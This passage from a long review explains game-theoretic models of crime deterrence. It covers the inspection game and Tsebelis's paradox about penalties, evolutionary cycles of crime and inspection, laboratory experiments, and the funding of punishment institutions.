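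Still, even with the weaker response, crime forecasts that hold the punishment rate constant would be wrong. Tabarrok gives the example of forecasts based on the number of young men, which would be too low when that number rises and too high when it falls. He concedes that governments may spend more on enforcement when crime rises, but argues that they do so slowly.

In *When Brute Force Fails*, a report to the US Department of Justice, Kleiman (2005) describes this as offenses "swamping" the enforcement system. Offenders, like prey animals, are safer in numbers. Kleiman was writing after the number of inmates in US prisons and jails had grown from about 300,000 in the mid-1970s to more than two million. The fall in crime seemed to him out of proportion to that increase.

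Where high and low crime are both stable, a temporary increase in enforcement can have a permanent effect because of the hysteresis described in the previous section. When the governor of Indiana sent state troopers to the city of Gary, critics objected that crime would return as soon as the troopers left. Tabarrok points out that this follows only if high crime was the only possible outcome, and that otherwise crime might have settled at a lower level. He offers this as a possibility and gives no figures for what happened in Gary.

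Kulick, Prieger and Kleiman (2016), in *Targeted Enforcement against Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products*, argue that when a policy change makes smuggling more profitable, enforcement does more good before the illegal market has grown than after. In the villagers' game, an authority needs a budget of about 0.43 per head if it acts while 60% still cooperate, but 0.8 if it waits until only 20% do.

Offenders may be slow to respond to a change in enforcement. In *A Dynamic Theory of Deterrence and Compliance*, Bekar and Carlaw (2022) assume that people estimate their chance of being caught from recent violations and arrests. The true chance rises with enforcement resources and falls with the number of violations. A crackdown then has to last long enough for people to notice it.

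Accidental violations can also move a population away from the good outcome. Nyborg and Telle (2003), in *The Role of Warnings in Regulation*, consider a regulator with a limited budget and firms that sometimes break a rule by mistake. If too many firms do so at once, prosecution becomes unlikely and deliberate violations become profitable. Suppose there are ten firms, compliance costs 10, the penalty is 15, and the regulator can prosecute three firms at a time. Breaking the rule is then cheaper than complying when at least four other firms are breaking it. If each firm has a 10% chance of a mistake in any period, at least four of a given firm's nine peers will break the rule by mistake about once in 120 periods.

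Nyborg and Telle show that warnings make accidental violations much less likely to spread. A firm that stops when warned uses none of the prosecution budget, so the regulator can still threaten to prosecute firms that broke the rule on purpose.

### Putting offenders in order

A fixed budget works well against few offenders, so an authority can gain by concentrating on a few. Kleiman developed this idea with Beau Kilmer in *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009) and explained it with a two-person game in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009). Al and Bob must each follow a rule that costs $10 to obey. The penalty for breaking it is $15, but the authority can punish only one person per round. If only one of them breaks the rule, he pays $15 for certain, but if both do, each has an even chance of paying, for an expected cost of $7.50.

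In the notation of the first section, R and S are −10, T is −15 and P is −7.5, so T − R is −5 and P − S is +2.5. The game is bistable, and in a large population of Als and Bobs the tipping point is one third cooperators. In Kleiman's version, Al moves first and knows that Bob will copy him. Al would lose $10 by obeying but expects to lose only $7.50 if they both break the rule, so both break it and one is punished. If the authority could punish two people per round, both would obey and it would punish nobody. Greater capacity can therefore reduce both crime and punishment.

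The authority can reach the same result without the extra capacity by announcing that it will punish Al if both break the rule. Al now faces a certain $15 penalty for breaking the rule, whatever Bob does, so he obeys. Bob is then the only possible target, so he obeys too. This also works with a third or fourth person, as long as each knows the order, because nobody wants to be the first violator.

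The argument still holds if people only copy those who do better, provided that they copy others in the same place in line. People first in line always do better by obeying. People second in line start obeying only once two thirds of those first in line obey.

However, the order must be public. If people do not know their place in it, each has an even chance of being first or second, and the expected punishment for breaking the rule is the same as it was without an order. This is why Kleiman stresses communicating threats directly to the people most likely to offend.

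The announcement also works only if detection is likely. If the authority detects a fraction q of violations, Al's expected penalty is 15q, which exceeds 10 only if q is above two thirds. Below that, Al breaks the rule and the chain of reasoning fails at its first step. Erev and colleagues (2010) found a similar limit in simulations of mild enforcement policies designed so that nobody wants to be the first violator. The policies worked even when the simulated people learned from experience instead of reasoning ahead, but their success depended heavily on the probability of detecting each violation.

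Kleiman's authority sees every violation but can't punish them all. The problem is harder for an inspector who can check only one person per round. If the inspector always checks Al, Bob can break the rules undetected. Deterring both in a single round would require checking each of them more than two thirds of the time, which is impossible with one check. Solan and Zhao (2017), in *Optimal Dynamic Inspection*, study this case over repeated rounds, with an inspector who commits in advance to a strategy for minimising violations.

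An authority can also concentrate its budget by place or by type of offence. Suppose ten districts of equal size each play the villagers' game, everyone defects, and the total budget is 0.15 per head. Spread evenly, this is less than the 0.2 per head needed even to protect a population that already cooperates. Concentrated on one district, it is 1.5 per head, and that district moves to full cooperation. Keeping it there takes just over 0.2 per head of that district, so the authority can spend the rest on the next one. It can convert three districts this way, which leaves just under 0.9 per head for a fourth, too little to convert a district where everyone defects.

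The authority could convert all ten districts if it used the same reserve to back the threat in every converted district, since it spends the reserve only when someone defects. However, the reserve might not be enough if several districts relapsed together.

Kleiman cites two real programmes built on this principle as evidence that such programmes are feasible. HOPE enforced probation conditions, and a programme in High Point cracked down on drug dealing with few arrests. Both differ from the game in many ways, including how the authorities chose whom to target, so their success or failure is weak evidence of how accurate the game is.

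### Which outcome to plan for

When two outcomes are stable, predicting a policy's effect requires a rule for which one will occur. Baker and Miceli examine several rules for crime. Payoff dominance selects the outcome that the players themselves prefer. Risk dominance selects the one with the larger basin of attraction. In a global game, each person has slightly inaccurate private information about the payoffs, and with two players and two actions this approach usually selects the risk-dominant outcome.

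Payoff dominance and risk dominance give different answers for Al and Bob. Each loses $7.50 on average if both break the rule and $10 if both obey, so payoff dominance selects crime. But the tipping point is one third, which is below one half, so risk dominance selects obedience. With a penalty of $12, the tipping point would be two thirds and both criteria would select crime. An authority that expects people to settle on the risk-dominant outcome needs a penalty of at least $13.34. An authority that plans for the worst case needs a penalty of more than $20, because obeying is then always cheaper than breaking the rule.

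The rule also affects how severe penalties for lesser crimes should be. *Preventing crime waves* (Bond and Hagerty, 2009) studies two potential offenders and an authority that can investigate only one. Each person can commit no crime, a moderate one or a severe one. The authority receives a rough signal of what each has done and investigates whoever looks worse.

Suppose the severe crime is worth 5.5 to an offender, the moderate one is worth half as much, and the maximum penalty is 10. If both people do the same thing, each has a 50% chance of being investigated. If one commits the severe crime and the other the moderate one, the first has a 66% chance and the second has a 34% chance.

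With the maximum penalty of 10 for both crimes, two severe offenders each expect 5.5 − 5 = 0.5. Switching to the moderate crime would give 2.75 − 3.4 = −0.65, and stopping would give 0, so the crime wave continues. Cutting the penalty for the moderate crime to 6 raises the payoff from switching to 2.75 − 2.04 = 0.71, above the 0.5 from staying, so one offender switches. The other now faces a 66% chance of a penalty of 10, expects −1.1 and stops. The first, now the only suspect, also expects a loss and stops, so the lighter penalty ends the crime wave.

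Bond and Hagerty prove that some reduction in the penalty for the moderate crime always helps if the high-crime outcome prevails whenever it is possible. If the low-crime outcome prevails instead, the reduction often does harm, because a light penalty can tempt honest people into moderate crime. For example, if the severe crime is worth 7 and the penalty for the moderate one is 5, the first person to commit the moderate crime has about a 66% chance of being investigated but still expects to gain 0.2. Under the maximum penalty, that person would expect to lose 3.1.

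They also find that more capacity for investigation can increase severe crime. When there are many offenders per investigation, a moderate offender among other moderate offenders is unlikely to be investigated, but would stand out by committing a worse crime. More investigations raise the risk for moderate offenders, which narrows the gap in risk between moderate and severe crime and gives them less reason to avoid the latter.

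When the signals are almost perfect and the penalties are 6 and 10, moderate offenders turn to severe crime once it is worth more than 18.8 to them, if there is one investigation for every ten people. With one for every three people, the threshold falls to 16. Extra investigations lower the threshold only in some conditions, and they also make it more likely that nobody commits any crime. Bond and Hagerty suggest that an agency with more money might do better to improve the information it uses to decide whom to investigate. In their model, better information reduces crime at every level of temptation if the low-crime outcome prevails.

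## Inspectors who respond to what they find

Most of the authorities described so far follow a rule that fixes how much they inspect. But a check takes time and effort, and an inspector who expects to find nothing has little reason to make one. The inspection game therefore lets inspectors choose the audit probability, just as citizens choose whether to obey the law.

### The game and its paradox

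One citizen meets one inspector. A citizen who obeys gets 0. A citizen who breaks the law gains g and loses F if the inspector checks. An inspector who does nothing gets 0, while a check costs k and earns r if it catches a defector. F is larger than g, and r is larger than k. In each cell, the citizen's payoff comes first:

| | Inspector checks | Inspector does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen breaks the law | g − F, r − k | g, 0 |
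| Citizen obeys | 0, −k | 0, 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If inspectors never check, citizens break the law, which makes checking worthwhile, but if they always check, citizens obey and the inspectors lose k without catching anyone. The only equilibrium is mixed, with each side choosing at random, using probabilities that make the other side's two options equally good.

Let a be the chance of a check and x the share of cooperators, so that the crime rate is 1 − x. Breaking the law pays g − aF on average, the same expression as under a constant audit probability, and it is zero when a = g/F. Checking pays (1 − x)r − k, which is zero when 1 − x = k/r. At equilibrium, therefore,

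crime rate = k/r and inspection rate = g/F

Each side's behaviour depends only on the other side's payoffs. With g = 1, F = 4, k = 1 and r = 5, 20% of citizens break the law and inspectors check 25% of the time. Doubling the fine F to 8 halves inspection to 12.5% and leaves the crime rate at 20%. The expected fine is 1 in both cases, because inspectors check half as often when the fine doubles. If they had kept checking 25% of the time, a lawbreaker would have lost a net 1 on average and everyone would have obeyed. Doubling the reward r to 10 instead cuts crime to 10% and leaves inspection at 25%.

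Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, concluded that a state that wants less crime should change the payoffs of the police, because heavier penalties only reduce enforcement. He accused economists in Becker's tradition of the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", treating a rational opponent as if it were a force of nature, like the weather. Unlike the chance of rain, the chance of a police check depends on how many people the police expect to catch.

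### Objections to the premises

Some critics questioned whether a single meeting between two players is the right model. In Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990), *Crime and Punishment: Are One-Shot, Two-Person Games Enough?*, Bianco argued for a repeated game and Ordeshook for one with more than two players. In a repeated game, the two sides could strike a deal in which the citizen obeys as long as the inspector stays away. Heavier penalties make such a deal easier to sustain and can therefore reduce crime. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, agree with Tsebelis that such deals are plausible only in small towns with few police officers and inhabitants.

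With the payoffs above, such a deal would not even benefit the citizen, who expects 0 with or without it. It would benefit the citizen if honest people also bore a cost K when inspected, as firms do in the tax game. At the mixed equilibrium, a citizen would then lose K a quarter of the time.

A more damaging objection is that the paradox requires r, the inspector's reward for a catch, to stay the same when the punishment F rises. Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment: Further Reflections on the Counterintuitive Results of Mixed Equilibria Games*, showed that Tsebelis's result holds for some kinds of link between the players and fails for others. Tax evasion is a case where it fails. Chiarini and Marzano (2016), in *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?*, use a game in which the tax agency keeps both the tax it recovers and the fine, so its reward for a catch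 is F and the crime rate is k/F instead of k/r. With g = 1 and k = 1, raising F from 4 to 8 halves both evasion and inspection, from 25% to 12.5%.

Chiarini and Marzano go further, arguing that payoffs in a game of crime can never be independent. That seems too strong, because a traffic officer on a fixed salary earns no more when parliament doubles the fine for speeding. Whether the paradox applies depends on how the state pays its inspectors.

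They also doubt that anyone would randomise at the right rate, since every choice gives the same payoff at the equilibrium. The usual answer, from the game theorist John Harsanyi, is that people's private payoffs differ slightly. Each person makes a definite choice, and the mixture appears only across the group. Tsebelis defended his result in *Penalty and Crime* (1993), deriving it again from a model with private information on both sides and from another with more than two strategies.

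The paradox also depends on inspectors being able to check as often as they like. Suppose they can check at most 10% of citizens. With a fine of F = 4, deterrence requires checking 25%, so everyone breaks the law and inspectors work at full capacity. Raising F to 12 lowers the required rate to 8.3%, which inspectors can manage, and crime falls from 100% to 20%. Raising the fine further reduces inspection but not crime. Heavier fines can therefore cut crime sharply where inspectors are overstretched, even if inspectors' rewards don't depend on the fine.

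### Cycles of crime and inspection

In an evolutionary version, nobody needs to randomise. There is a population of citizens and another of inspectors, and members of each copy those in their own group who do better. The share of inspectors who check is the audit probability a. The replicator equations are

dx/dt = −x(1 − x)(g − aF)

da/dt = a(1 − a)[(1 − x)r − k]

Cooperators become more common when a is above g/F, and checking becomes more common when crime is above k/r. The mixed equilibrium is a rest point, but a population that starts elsewhere does not move to it. Suppose that, with the payoffs of the example, half of citizens break the law and half of inspectors check. Checking is profitable and crime is not, so checking rises while crime falls. Once crime drops below 20%, checking is no longer profitable and declines. When fewer than 25% of inspectors check, crime grows again, and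 when crime passes 20%, checking rises again.

The system then repeats the same loop, along which the quantity

aᵍ(1 − a)^(F − g) · (1 − x)ᵏ · x^(r − k)

never changes. This makes it possible to calculate the extremes of the cycle for the two fines:

| Fine F | Average crime | Range of crime | Average inspection | Range of inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 2% to 58% | 25% | 3% to 67% |
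| 8 | 20% | 0.3% to 76% | 12.5% | 0.2% to 57% |

The averages over a full cycle equal the mixed equilibrium values. Dividing the second equation by a(1 − a) makes its left side the rate of change of ln[a/(1 − a)]. This quantity returns to its starting value after each cycle, so (1 − x)r − k must average zero. The paradox therefore still holds in the long-run average. From this starting point, the heavier fine makes both the quiet periods and the crime waves more extreme.

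Salomão and da Silva Rocha (2018), in *Environmental Policy Regulation and Corporate Compliance in a Spatial Evolutionary Game Model*, found the same pattern in a game between polluting firms and auditors. The rest point in their example has 30% of firms polluting and 78% of auditors inspecting. Starting from 65% polluting and 35% inspecting, pollution fell to about 5% of firms, the auditors became lenient until only about 10% inspected, and pollution returned. On a spatial network where firms and auditors copied only their neighbours, the result depended on the cost of inspection. The cycles could continue or give way to a lasting equilibrium with less pollution, but if inspection cost too much, auditing became ineffective and the few compliant firms disappeared.

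### Increasing enforcement with a delay

More crime leads to more inspection, which reduces crime. Increasing enforcement has the same negative feedback, and there it leads to a stable mixture. In the replicator equations, however, the crime rate determines how fast inspection changes, not its level. Inspection keeps rising while crime is above k/r, even if crime is already falling, so it peaks too late and stays high for too long.

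The cycles disappear if inspectors respond without delay. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) replaces the population of inspectors with a single one who sees the current crime rate and immediately chooses the most profitable level of inspection. Each extra check costs more than the one before, so the best level rises smoothly with the crime rate. Citizens still imitate one another. Full honesty and universal crime are both unstable, and the population settles at a mix of honest and criminal citizens.

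Their inspector collects the fines and suffers a loss from every undetected crime, so the penalty affects crime. If the cost of inspection grows with the square of its level, doubling the penalty F cuts crime to a quarter. Crime halves once because each catch is worth twice as much to the inspector, and again because a heavier penalty requires fewer checks, which lowers the cost of the last check.

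Kolokoltsov and colleagues also added a social norm, an unease about breaking the law that fades quickly once crime passes a certain level. The population can then have two stable mixtures, one with little crime and one with a lot, and hysteresis appears again. If a small cut in the fine makes crime jump, restoring the old fine does not bring it back down.

In another version, citizens choose how serious a crime to commit, and the fine is proportional to its seriousness. The equilibrium then determines only the average amount of crime. A few serious offenders would give the inspector the same reason to check as many minor ones, so two societies with the same enforcement could have very different kinds of crime.

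In the replicator equations, each starting point has its own cycle, and a population pushed off one cycle follows another. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, nevertheless call these stable limit cycles. In a finite population, chance keeps moving the population between cycles until one of the strategies dies out.

### When one strategy dies out

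Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, with k = 1 and r = 4. At the start, half of the citizens broke the law and half of the inspectors checked. At each step, one citizen and one inspector each compared their payoff from a single encounter with that of another member of their own group. If the other had done better, they copied that person with a probability proportional to the difference. Each simulation ended when all citizens behaved alike and all inspectors behaved alike. The researchers ran 100,000 simulations for each combination of g and F and counted how often crime died out.

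Crime almost always disappeared when the fine was either very large or barely above the gain from crime, and it was most likely to take over at fines in between. The fine's absolute size mattered as well as its ratio to the gain. With a fine of only 10, crime was not reliably suppressed even when the gain was tiny.

The paths that the deterministic equations follow help to explain this. The table gives them for g = 5, with the same starting shares and population sizes as in the simulations:

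| Fine F | Fewest defectors (of 1,000) | Inspectors who check (of 100) | Likely result of chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 61 | 17 to 100 | Every inspector checks, and crime dies out |
| 20 | 57 | 2 to 68 | No inspector checks, and crime takes over |
| 100 | fewer than 1 | close to 0, up to 53 | The last defector disappears before inspection collapses |

A fine just above the gain from defecting deters people only if nearly all inspectors check, so checking spreads until every inspector does it. At the intermediate fine, only about two inspectors still check while dozens of defectors remain. If those two also stop, the others have no checking inspector to copy, and defectors keep their gain with no risk of a fine. A very heavy fine removes the defectors before the inspectors stop checking.

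Ishikawa and Fontanari conclude that policy should aim for one of the two extremes. The evidence for this is weak because it depends on strategies that die out in their simulation never returning. In the final state under a light fine, all 100 inspectors bear the cost of checks that find nothing. Any inspector who tried stopping would do better and be imitated, and crime could then return. Even occasional experiments of this kind would undo the result.

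The benefit of heavy fines also depends on how people imitate each other. With a gain of g = 5 and a fine of F = 100, a caught defector who compares payoffs with an honest citizen always switches. An honest citizen who sees a successful defector switches only 5% of the time, and inspectors who see a better-paid colleague switch at most 3% of the time. If people copied anyone who did better, by any margin, raising the fine further above the gain would make no difference.

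Ishikawa and Fontanari also examined what happens when inspectors are very rare compared with citizens. Since one member of each population can switch at each step, a small group of inspectors changes its behaviour much faster than a large group of citizens. The starting crime rate then decides the outcome, and g and F play no part in it:

- If crime starts above k/r, inspectors quickly all decide to check, and crime dies out.
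- If it starts below k/r, they quickly all stop, and crime takes over.

In the simulations, k/r was 25%. With few inspectors, crime tended to take over when only 10% of citizens broke the law at the start, and to die out when the starting share was well above the threshold. With more inspectors, the starting share made almost no difference, and crime became more likely to die out as the number of inspectors grew.

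So a population with little crime can end up worse than one with a lot, because its inspectors have nothing to do and disappear. Again, this happens only if nobody ever resumes inspecting. A government can hire new inspectors when crime rises, and crime would then rise and fall in a cycle instead of taking over. In the deterministic equations with very few inspectors and k/r at 20%, crime that starts at 50% swings between about 4% and 50%, whatever the fine.

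### Inspectors who commit or look ahead

The paradox arises because inspectors cannot commit to keep checking when there is nothing to find. With g = 1 and F = 4, if an authority could commit to checking slightly more than 25% of citizens whatever the crime rate, the audit probability would be constant, as in the earlier models, and everyone would obey.

An inspector who cares only about catches would not make this promise. The inspector's average payoff is 0 at the mixed equilibrium, while keeping the promise means checking a quarter of citizens, all of them honest, which costs 0.25 per citizen and earns nothing. The promise becomes worthwhile if the authority also bears enough harm from every crime, caught or not. Since 20% of citizens commit crimes at the equilibrium, the harm per crime must exceed 1.25. If F is 8, checking one citizen in eight is enough to deter crime, and the threshold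 falls to 0.625. Heavier penalties are useful to an authority that can commit, because they deter crime with fewer inspections, as Becker argued.

Committing to an inspection schedule can deter violations without additional inspections. In von Stengel (2016), *Recursive inspection games*, an inspector has a limited number of inspections to spread over time. If the inspector announces a random schedule and sticks to it, the other player obeys the law as long as inspections remain. Without the announcement, the other player sometimes breaks the law, even though the inspector follows the same schedule.

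Keeping the promise is difficult because each check of an honest population wastes k. Patience may substitute for a binding promise. In *Inspection games with long-run inspectors* (2010), Andreozzi studies a single inspector who plans for the long run and a population of short-sighted citizens with limited rationality. The inspector must choose the best path of inspection over time, and Andreozzi shows that this problem can be solved explicitly. A patient inspector has a reason to keep checking after crime becomes rare, because relaxing now means more crime later.

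In the model of Kolokoltsov and colleagues, an inspector who plans far ahead ends up with the same steady level of crime as one who considers only the present. At that level, the fines the inspector collects exactly cover the losses from undetected crime, so the inspector would gain nothing from a lower crime rate. An authority that depends on fines and has no other reason to want honesty has little reason to plan for a law-abiding population.

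The steady state also becomes harder to reach. For each crime rate near it, only one level of inspection leads there, and any other level moves crime and inspection away from it. If each check costs less as inspection increases, the system spirals away from the steady state. The inspector does almost nothing while crime is low, since small-scale enforcement is expensive per check, and then cracks down when crime is high.

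### The inspection game in the laboratory

*Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) tested the paradox with 196 people. Heavier punishment reduced inspection, as Tsebelis had predicted, but it also reduced crime. Rauhut and Junker describe in detail the design of what appear to be the same sessions.

The participants, at the University of Leipzig, first earned money in a knowledge quiz. Half of them then became inspectors and half potential thieves, and everyone kept the same role for 30 rounds. In each round, the computer formed new groups of four, with two potential thieves who could steal from each other and two inspectors, each assigned to one of them. A theft brought the thief 5 points and cost the victim 10. An inspection cost 5 points and earned 10 if it uncovered a theft. The fine was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. Some sessions began with the low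 fine and others with the high one, so the researchers could separate the effect of the fine from the effect of experience.

With these payoffs, k/r is 50%, so the crime rate should have been 50% under either fine. Inspection should have fallen from 83% to 20%. The table gives the range that contains the middle half of the 15 rounds played under each fine:

| | Fine of 6 | Fine of 25 |
|---|---|---|
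| Crime, predicted | 50% | 50% |
| Crime, low fine first | 54–66% | 33–46% |
| Crime, high fine first | 64–72% | 44–52% |
| Inspection, predicted | 83% | 20% |
| Inspection, low fine first | 48–56% | 31–40% |
| Inspection, high fine first | 54–64% | 42–56% |

Inspection changed in the direction the theory predicted but by much less, so crime fell when the fine rose. In a statistical analysis that accounted for each person making 15 decisions under each fine, Rauhut and Junker found that the fine had highly significant effects on both crime and inspection, with the larger effect on crime.

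Few participants played the best response to what the others were doing. With the low fine and an inspection rate of 55%, stealing earned 1.7 points on average, yet about a third of potential thieves did not steal. With the high fine and an inspection rate of 40%, stealing lost 5 points on average, yet about four in ten potential thieves still stole.

Rauhut and Junker tried to explain the results with simulated players who estimate the other side's behaviour from their own experience. Without randomness, these players reproduced the predicted averages, with large swings in crime and inspection. The researchers then added random errors to either the players' estimates or their decisions. Errors in the decisions fitted the data better, and the fit was best when about half of each decision was random. The researchers conclude that punishment deters crime because people are not fully rational.

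The experiment supports the weaker conclusion that people respond to their own payoffs more than they would in equilibrium. A model in which decisions are half random describes how far people are from equilibrium but doesn't explain why. Participants also differed consistently in how often they stole or inspected. Some may have disliked stealing whatever the odds, and a model that assumes the same random errors for everyone cannot capture this.

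The gap may also exist because the experiment was too short. Rauhut's analysis of learning found that people adjusted only slowly to what the other side did. In the replicator equations, too, a higher fine reduces crime at first, and inspection falls only afterwards. Fifteen rounds under each fine may have been enough for crime to fall but too few for inspection to fall as far as the theory predicts. The experiment cannot rule out that crime would have recovered over a longer period.

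Tsebelis's advice to change the inspectors' payoffs worked better. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) raised the incentives for inspection in a similar experiment with 200 people. Crime fell, as the theory predicts, but inspection increased when it should have stayed the same. In both experiments people responded to their own incentives as well as their opponents', whereas at the mixed equilibrium only the opponents' incentives should matter.

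## Who pays for enforcement, and who checks the inspectors

In the earlier models, the authority already exists and usually gets its money from outside the game. In practice, someone has to pay for enforcement, and each person would prefer that someone else pay. Someone also has to keep the enforcers honest.

### Free-riding on the police

Under peer punishment, individuals punish the defectors they meet and bear the cost themselves, so they pay only when there is someone to punish. Under pool punishment, people pay in advance into a fund that punishes defectors, as when a village hires a guard, and they pay even when no one defects. An outside authority spends money that does not come from the players.

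Each of the five villagers can put 1 into a fund for a well, where every contribution is tripled and split equally among the other four. A villager can also pay 0.7 to take 0.7 from a defector. If four villagers contribute and punish and the fifth defects, the defector receives 3, loses 2.8 and ends with 0.2. Each punisher ends with 2.25 − 1 − 0.7 = 0.55, so defecting leaves a villager worse off. But a villager who contributes and leaves the punishing to the other three ends with 1.25. The defector then loses only 2.1 and ends with 0.9, more than any of the punishers.

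Someone who cooperates without contributing to enforcement is a second-order free-rider. Punishing these people only moves the problem up a level, because somebody must then punish those who fail to punish them. Peer punishers also have trouble identifying second-order free-riders, because when nobody defects, a cooperator who would never punish looks the same as one who would.

Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2010) pointed out in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* that pool punishment makes second-order free-riders easy to identify, because they haven't paid into the fund. They compared pool and peer punishment in the villagers' game, with players who could also stay out and earn 1. A pool punisher pays 0.7 in advance, and each pool punisher in a group adds 0.7 to the fine. In a group of five pool punishers, each earns 2 − 0.7 = 1.3. If one of them instead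 contributes to the well but not to the fund, that player earns 2, or 2 − 4 × 0.7 = −0.8 if the fund also fines second-order free-riders.

Sigmund and colleagues assumed that people always copy whoever earns more and very rarely try something at random. The population then spends nearly all its time with everyone using the same strategy. How long each strategy lasts depends on how easily a single newcomer of another kind can take over. For a population of 100, their formulas give these long-run shares of time:

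| Punishment available | Second-order free-riders go unpunished | Second-order free-riders are fined |
|---|---|---|
| Pool only | 14% pool punishers | 100% pool punishers |
| Peer only | 94% peer punishers | 94% peer punishers |
| Both | 95% peer punishers | 100% pool punishers |

Without second-order fines, pool punishers die out once one player stops contributing to the punishment fund, because that player saves 0.7 and the others copy them. Defectors then spread, people leave the game, and the cycle starts again. Peer punishers last longer because, when there are no defectors, they earn 2, the same as a plain cooperator. A plain cooperator can then take over only by luck, with a probability of 1 in 100.

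The pool regime is more stable, but a villager in it earns 35% less than one among peer punishers. When players switched strategy at random about 1% of the time, cooperation under peer punishment collapsed and most players stayed out, while the pool regime survived much higher rates of random switching. Under both systems, defectors take over in the long run unless players can stay out.

Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, found that most participants chose pool punishment when it also punished second-order free-riders. Sasaki, Uchida and Chen (2015), in *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods*, found that pool punishment rarely emerges in very large populations, even when people can opt out. A fund that rewards cooperation can start the process, provided that it also rewards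 people who pay for punishment. The reward fund disappears once pool punishers have taken over.

### An institution that needs enough supporters

In the model of Sigmund and colleagues, fines grow with the number of punishers, so a lone defector may lose far more than deterrence requires. *Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2024) instead fixes the fines and lets the institution act only if at least a fraction ζ of the group supports it. Defectors pay a fine F, and those who contribute c to the common good but nothing to the institution pay a smaller fine αF. If there are too few supporters, each pays k and gets no enforcement. Once there are enough supporters, they share the minimum cost, so each pays only ζk if everyone joins.

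A population of supporters is stable when

ζk < αF and ζk + c < F

Under the first condition, supporting the institution costs less than the fine for not supporting it, which keeps out second-order free-riders. The second condition keeps out defectors. The return on the common good appears in neither condition, because a player's share of it does not depend on that player's own choice. Raising the return therefore gives players no more reason to pay for enforcement.

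For example, suppose a group of 50 needs 10 supporters, with c = 1, k = 1.5, F = 3 and α = 0.2. Each supporter in a full group pays 0.3, which is less than the fine of 0.6 for not supporting the institution, and both conditions hold. If α drops to 0.05, the fine falls to 0.15, and plain cooperators replace the supporters until the institution collapses and defectors take over. Without cost sharing, each supporter would pay 1.5, which is more than the 0.6 fine, so the institution would fail even at α = 0.2.

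Full defection is always stable, so the institution also needs enough supporters at the start. In large groups with these values, supporters need to make up about 20% of the population to prevail if everyone else defects, but 50% if everyone else is a plain cooperator. The threshold is higher against plain cooperators, who are second-order free-riders, because they face a smaller fine than defectors.

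Ishikawa and Fontanari also simulated finite populations in which the fine for not supporting the institution was too small. Plain cooperators sometimes took over permanently. This was more likely when they started as a very small share of the population, probably because supporters then kept the institution going until the last defector was gone. As in their model of inspectors, this result depends on strategies never returning once they die out.

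### Supporters and opportunists

Second-order free-riding does less harm if people can see whether an institution exists before they choose. García and Traulsen (2019), in *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, let players use every combination of supporting or not supporting a fund and cooperating or defecting in response to it. Supporters, who pay k for the fund, ended up coexisting with opportunists, who pay nothing and cooperate only when they see a fund in place.

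One supporter is enough to set up the fund, so a supporter always earns rc − c − k, where r is the factor by which contributions grow. An opportunist earns rc − c if at least one of the other n − 1 group members is a supporter, and nothing otherwise. The two payoffs are equal when the share of opportunists is

[k / (rc − c)]^(1/(n − 1))

With the villagers' numbers and k = 0.7, this gives 77% opportunists and 23% supporters, and 73% of groups have a fund. In groups of 50, 2% are supporters, but 66% of groups still have a fund. Everyone earns 1.3 on average, the same as in a population where all pay into the fund, and cooperation no longer needs the option to stay out. The result for large groups depends on a single supporter being able to pay for the fund, at a price that does not rise with the number of people it polices.

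García and Traulsen also allowed funds that punish cooperators. Such funds reduced cooperation by about 6 percentage points when players could not see which funds existed. When players could see this, supporters and opportunists kept the funds that punish cooperators out.

### The cheapest incentive that works

An outside authority does not need to recruit supporters, but it wants to spend as little as possible. In *Cost optimisation of hybrid institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations*, Duong, Durbac and Han (2023) calculated how little it can spend in a population of N players, where a cooperator pays a cost c to give a partner a benefit b. The authority fines every defector θ or pays every cooperator a reward θ. Players copy each other by the Fermi rule with intensity of selection β, and new strategies rarely appear.

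The authority first sets ω, the share of time that it wants the population to spend cooperating. The smallest incentive that achieves this is

θ = c + b/(N − 1) + ln[ω/(1 − ω)] / [β(N − 1)]

The first two terms cancel the defector's advantage. The b/(N − 1) term arises because players do not meet themselves, so a defector meets slightly more cooperators than a cooperator does. The last term is the extra amount needed to make cooperation the usual state.

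The expected cost takes three steps:

1. For each possible number j of cooperators, the Fermi rule gives the chance that the next change adds or removes one.
2. These chances determine how often the population visits each j between the arrival of a single newcomer and the moment when one strategy has taken over.
3. Each visit costs (N − j)θ if the authority fines defectors and one unit of spending takes one unit from a defector. The expected cost is the sum over all visits.

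The authority then picks the incentive with the lowest expected cost among those that meet its target. The table applies this to fines in the first irrigation example (c = 1, b = 2), with ten farmers and β = 10. The third column assumes the newcomer is equally likely to be a defector among cooperators or a cooperator among defectors. The last column follows Duong, Durbac and Han (2025), *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games*, in weighting these cases by how often the population is in each state.

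| Fine θ | Time spent cooperating | Cost, both starts equally likely | Cost, starts weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 209 | 117 |
| 1.222 | 50% | 346 | 346 |
| 1.25 | 92% | 325 | 148 |
| 1.5 | 100% | 234 | 19 |
| 2 | 100% | 294 | 22 |

A fine of 1.247 is enough to keep the farmers cooperating 90% of the time, but a fine of 1.5 costs the authority less in total. At a fine of 1.222, neither strategy has an advantage, so the population drifts back and forth while the authority keeps paying. A larger fine shortens this period. The smallest sufficient incentive is therefore the cheapest only where the total cost rises steadily with the size of the incentive, θ. Otherwise, Duong and colleagues search for the minimum cost numerically.

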